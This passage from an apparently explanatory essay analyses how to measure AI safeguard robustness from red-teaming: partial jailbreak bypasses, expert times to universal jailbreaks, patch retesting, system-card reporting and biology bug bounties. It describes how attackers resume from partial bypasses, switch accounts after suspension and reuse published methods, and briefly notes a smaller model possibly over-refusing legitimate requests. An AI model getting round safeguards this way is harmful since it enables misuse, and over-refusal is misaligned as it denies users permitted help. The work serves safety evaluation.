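The developer can test the trend at lower levels, for instance by using the number of attempts that got two and four recipes to predict how many got six. A failed prediction would be a good reason to abandon the extrapolation, but a successful one would support the trend only up to six recipes. It would not show the effect of a monitor that starts working at seven. The developer has to test that monitor separately, against attacks that have already reached the seventh recipe.

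## What happens after a partial bypass is found?

An attacker who partly bypasses a safeguard can start the next attempt from that point, so later attempts no longer repeat the earlier ones. Aircraft near misses are different because the pilots aren't trying to collide.

Suppose, as in one of the restart examples, that one attempt in 20 gets a first recipe and 2% of those go on to get all eight. Someone who starts from nothing every time has a 0.1% chance per attempt, or 9.5% over 100 attempts. Someone who saves the first conversation that yields a recipe, and spends the remaining attempts continuing it, has a 79% chance. (This assumes that none of these conversations is a dead end.)

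How much attackers learn depends on what they can see, and testers often see more than the refusal an ordinary user gets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), outside firms that attacked the company's flagship model received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards. OpenAI's own red-teamers could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. If testers with this much information fail to find a full bypass, their failure is stronger evidence against one than if they had seen only refusals.

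Real attackers also risk losing access, because OpenAI may restrict or suspend accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. If each attempt to complete a partial bypass has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the account suspended, an attacker has about a 29% chance of succeeding before being suspended. A new account would let them keep trying.

Attackers can also build on one another's partial results. Soon after Claude Fable 5 launched, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed the claim, and VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* adds that the company found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Even if Anthropic was right, a published method that defeats one layer would save later attackers the work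 of finding it.

### A search cut off early

Testing usually ends when time or money runs out, so a campaign that finds no full bypass is often an unfinished search. Statisticians call such a record censored. Similarly, when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long.

Three hypothetical teams each spend 100 hours on the restaurant assistant without finding a full bypass. One gets its first recipe at hour 95, another gets one at hour 10 and then makes no further progress, and the third gets none. An analyst who counts only full bypasses would treat the three campaigns as identical.

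For a simple model, suppose that half of all partial bypasses are dead ends. The other half take another 20 hours of work to complete on average, with the same chance of completion in every hour. After *t* hours without completion, the probability that a partial bypass is not a dead end is

e^(−*t*/20) / (1 + e^(−*t*/20)).

This starts at 50% and falls to 44% after five hours and to 1% after 90. Suppose also that a team without a partial bypass takes an average of 100 hours to find one. The table shows what would happen if each team continued for another 20 hours.

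| Result of the first 100 hours | Chance of a full bypass in the next 20 |
|---|---|
| Partial bypass at hour 95 | 28% |
| Partial bypass at hour 10, then no progress | 0.7% |
| No partial bypass | 3.4% |

The worst case for the developer is a team that stops just after making progress, because it had a promising lead and barely tested it. The second team's 90 fruitless hours are good evidence that its lead won't produce a full bypass. Dropping that lead and starting again would raise its chance of finding one to 3.4%.

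The first two teams' chances differ only because their leads might be dead ends. If every partial bypass took 20 more hours on average, both teams would have a 63% chance, however long they had already been stuck.

The completion probability therefore means little without a time limit. When ten partial bypasses produced no full one, the 95% upper limit on that probability was 26%, but the calculation didn't account for how long the testers had worked on each. Suppose all ten were equally promising and the testers spent one hour on each. Those ten hours of work can't rule out a 95% chance of completion for someone who spends ten hours on a single partial bypass. If the testers had spent 20 hours on each, the upper limit for that person would be 14%.

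### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body where Davies works, measures the strength of a safeguard by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers have found one in every system they have tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems reliably gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would.

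The institute compared the safeguards of two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert bypassed the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known vulnerability. Bypassing the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

The ratio of about 40 is uncertain because it rests on one time for each system. If times to success vary as much as they do in the model of the three teams, a single time of seven hours is compatible with an average from two hours to more than 270 hours. The true ratio between the two averages could be anywhere from barely above one to more than 1,500. Real times may vary less, and the use of a known attack on the earlier system is a good reason to think that system really was weaker.

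These times also show how easily a short test can mislead. If a universal jailbreak of the later system took seven hours to find on average, a five-hour campaign would have had about an even chance of finding none. Its testers might have reported a few partial answers and no full bypasses.

Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Someone who saw only the ten-minute result might have thought the biological safeguards were close to failing. They took about 30 times as long to defeat, though that is still less than a day's work for an expert.

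He calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever developers improved their defenses. A time measured with last year's methods may therefore overstate how long this year's attackers would need. The comparison of the two systems also measured whether the model complied, and the institute warns that compliance may not reflect whether a novice could use the answers.

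### What did the patch remove?

A developer who learns of a partial bypass can change the safeguard, but blocking the reported attack may not remove the weakness behind it. A patch might block only the exact form that the tester reported, so that a slightly different version still works. A better patch would block every version of that method. A patch could also fix a weakness that seemingly unrelated attacks relied on, and some of those attacks would then stop working too.

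Retesting can distinguish these outcomes if the testers keep some attacks secret from the people who write the patch.

| What the patch removed | Reported attack | New versions of it | Unrelated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the visible form | Blocked | Still work | Still work |
| The whole method | Blocked | Blocked | Still work |
| A shared weakness | Blocked | Blocked | Fewer work |

Testers should also send harmless requests, because an assistant that refused everything would pass all these retests. OpenAI says the better jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

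Patching only the visible form of a partial bypass can lower a graded bound without making the system safer. Suppose the restaurant's developer blocks the exact wording of nine of the ten attacks that partly succeeded, then repeats the same 1,000 attempts. With one partial bypass left and a completion probability of at most one in ten, the upper limit on the probability of a full bypass falls from 0.0017 to about 0.0005, but attackers who reword their requests would still get as far as before. As with repaired faults in nuclear plants, the developer needs direct evidence that the repair works before giving the original failures less weight.

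OpenAI ran several tests of this kind before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It replayed old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of established attacks and searched automatically for new methods. The replays showed no material decline. Neither the previously reported cyberattack jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit on the benchmark OpenAI used. The automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks and says it is still testing those protections against new and adapted attacks.

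The results on variations are the most encouraging, since they suggest that the safeguards do more than recognize old prompts. But these results cover only variations of attacks that OpenAI already knew about. The new jailbreaks show that other weaknesses remained, and retesting the patches for them would be the best way to learn whether those patches fixed more than the specific attacks that were found.

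In a separate test, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The test did not include the classifiers that protect the released product. Astra withheld unsafe help on 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison exaggerates the improvement because the attacking models had not targeted Astra.

Half of these prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes them a better test of whether the training removed a shared weakness. Even if all of Astra's failures on high-risk biology were in that half, it would have resisted about 95% of the biology prompts from that attacker. By the same reasoning, it resisted at least 83% of that attacker's cyberattack prompts. The benefit of the training therefore extended beyond the attacker used in it, although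 the two attackers may have used similar methods.

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adjust to the model's replies over several turns, which is closer to how a determined attacker behaves than a fixed list of prompts. The model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the results for different budgets show how much persistence helps the attacker. Astra did better than earlier models on this test.

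### Partial results in system cards

The system cards that developers publish to describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards are often the public's main source of information about red-teaming before release. To calculate a graded bound, a reader would need to know how many partial bypasses testers found, how far each one got and how much work went into the search.

Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards. OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak got help that its policies were supposed to block, and then whether the attack had made the model less capable. OpenAI reports that the firms found no jailbreaks that met its severity criteria. The card's account of this testing doesn't give the number of attempts, the hours worked or the number of lesser jailbreaks, so the firms may have found nothing at all or dozens of near misses. Without the number of attempts, a reader also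 can't calculate the standard upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are observed.

The card does give one measure of effort, an estimate that part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent chips, counting only the model under attack. That is a very large search, but the figure doesn't show how many independent attempts it included.

The card also includes results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When SecureBio assessed the earlier model, it noted that responses which aren't refusals can vary substantially in risk. Without a grade for each response to the other 17.1% of requests, we can't tell which responses contained useful harmful information.

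Developers can also leave out the details of earlier full bypasses when they describe improvements in general terms. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it improved its safeguards' coverage of universal jailbreaks found through automated red-teaming. So OpenAI had found full bypasses, but in this brief account it doesn't say how many or whether partial ones came first.

Anthropic's Fable models raise a different grading problem. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request related to cyberattacks, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. A grader that compared such an answer with one from Fable 5 without these classifiers might record a partial bypass even though the classifiers had worked as designed. To avoid this mistake, the grader would need a log of which model answered.

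Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with additional safeguards on Fable. If an attack gets only a partial answer from Fable, running the same attack on Mythos could show whether those safeguards or the attack itself degraded the answer.

### What bounties pay for

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. It offered prizes for several degrees of success, and the prizes changed in later programs.

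| OpenAI biology bounty | Questions | One method answers all | Several methods answer all | Partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 | Discretionary |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 | Discretionary |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5 | $25,000 | None listed | Discretionary |
| Ongoing program, July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 | None listed | Discretionary |

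The standard for a full success changed along with the prizes. For the GPT-5 bounty, OpenAI added a requirement that the winning prompt not trigger its moderation system. A prompt that got all ten answers but triggered moderation would have met the written terms in July 2025 and failed them in August. Both programs also required a single prompt that worked from a new chat, so an attack that built up over a long conversation would not have qualified for the top prize.

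These terms affect which partial bypasses developers hear about. Suppose a tester has six answers out of ten and thinks there is a 20% chance of getting the rest. If reporting the method now would lead OpenAI to patch it, the tester would give up an expected $5,000 from the $25,000 prize. An uncertain award for partial success might not be worth that much. A $50,000 prize would raise the expected loss to $10,000, giving testers more reason to keep quiet about a promising partial bypass.

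Testers in this position would mostly report leads they had abandoned. The reported partial bypasses would then include too many dead ends, and an analyst who relied on them would underestimate the completion probability. Paying well for every partial bypass would probably bring in more promising leads, but testers might then stop early, as some may have done in Anthropic's 2025 bounty.

Outsiders can't correct for this because they don't see the reports. The terms of both 2025 bounties put all prompts, responses, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI required one for the July 2026 program too. There are good reasons not to publish a working attack on a biological safeguard, but the number of partial bypasses and the time spent on each would reveal much less than the prompts. Under these terms, the public learns those figures only if OpenAI chooses to release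 them.

### Could public records show how often partial bypasses become full ones?

Public records show both partial and full bypasses of several systems, including the one in Anthropic's public demonstration and the two-stage cascade. The UK institute's testers succeeded against every system they tried, so these experts, with the time they had, always got beyond a partial result.

None of this gives a reliable probability that a partial bypass of another safeguard will become a full one. Cases that end in a full bypass are more likely to be worth reporting, while a partial bypass that nobody pursued may leave no public record. The UK institute's times run from the start of the search to the universal jailbreak, but an analyst would also need to know when the first partial success came. The dispute over Fable 5 is even less informative. VPN Central reports that the government gave Anthropic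 only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, so outsiders had no record for checking whether anyone could extend it.

Fast patching makes the problem worse, though it is sensible for safety. OpenAI has a rapid-remediation process that addresses weaknesses while testing continues, which can stop testers from finding out whether the most promising partial bypasses would have led to full ones.

For example, suppose testers find ten partial bypasses of the restaurant assistant. Five would take another 20 hours to complete on average, and the other five cannot be completed. The developer patches each of the first five after an hour of follow-up work, while the testers spend 50 hours on each of the others. There is a 78% chance that none of the ten becomes a full bypass. If none does, an analyst would count 255 hours without a success and calculate a 95% upper limit of 21% on the chance of completing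 a partial bypass within 20 hours, although the true chance, averaged over all ten, is 32%.

Developers could avoid this bias by patching the public system immediately and letting trusted testers continue on a private copy without the patch. The testers would spend the same amount of time on each partial bypass, or on each of a random sample if there were too many, and record whether they turned it into a full bypass. If they spent 20 hours on each of 29 partial bypasses and completed none, the upper limit on the probability of completing one within 20 hours would be about 10%. That would take 580 hours, less than the Fable 5 bounty reportedly took.
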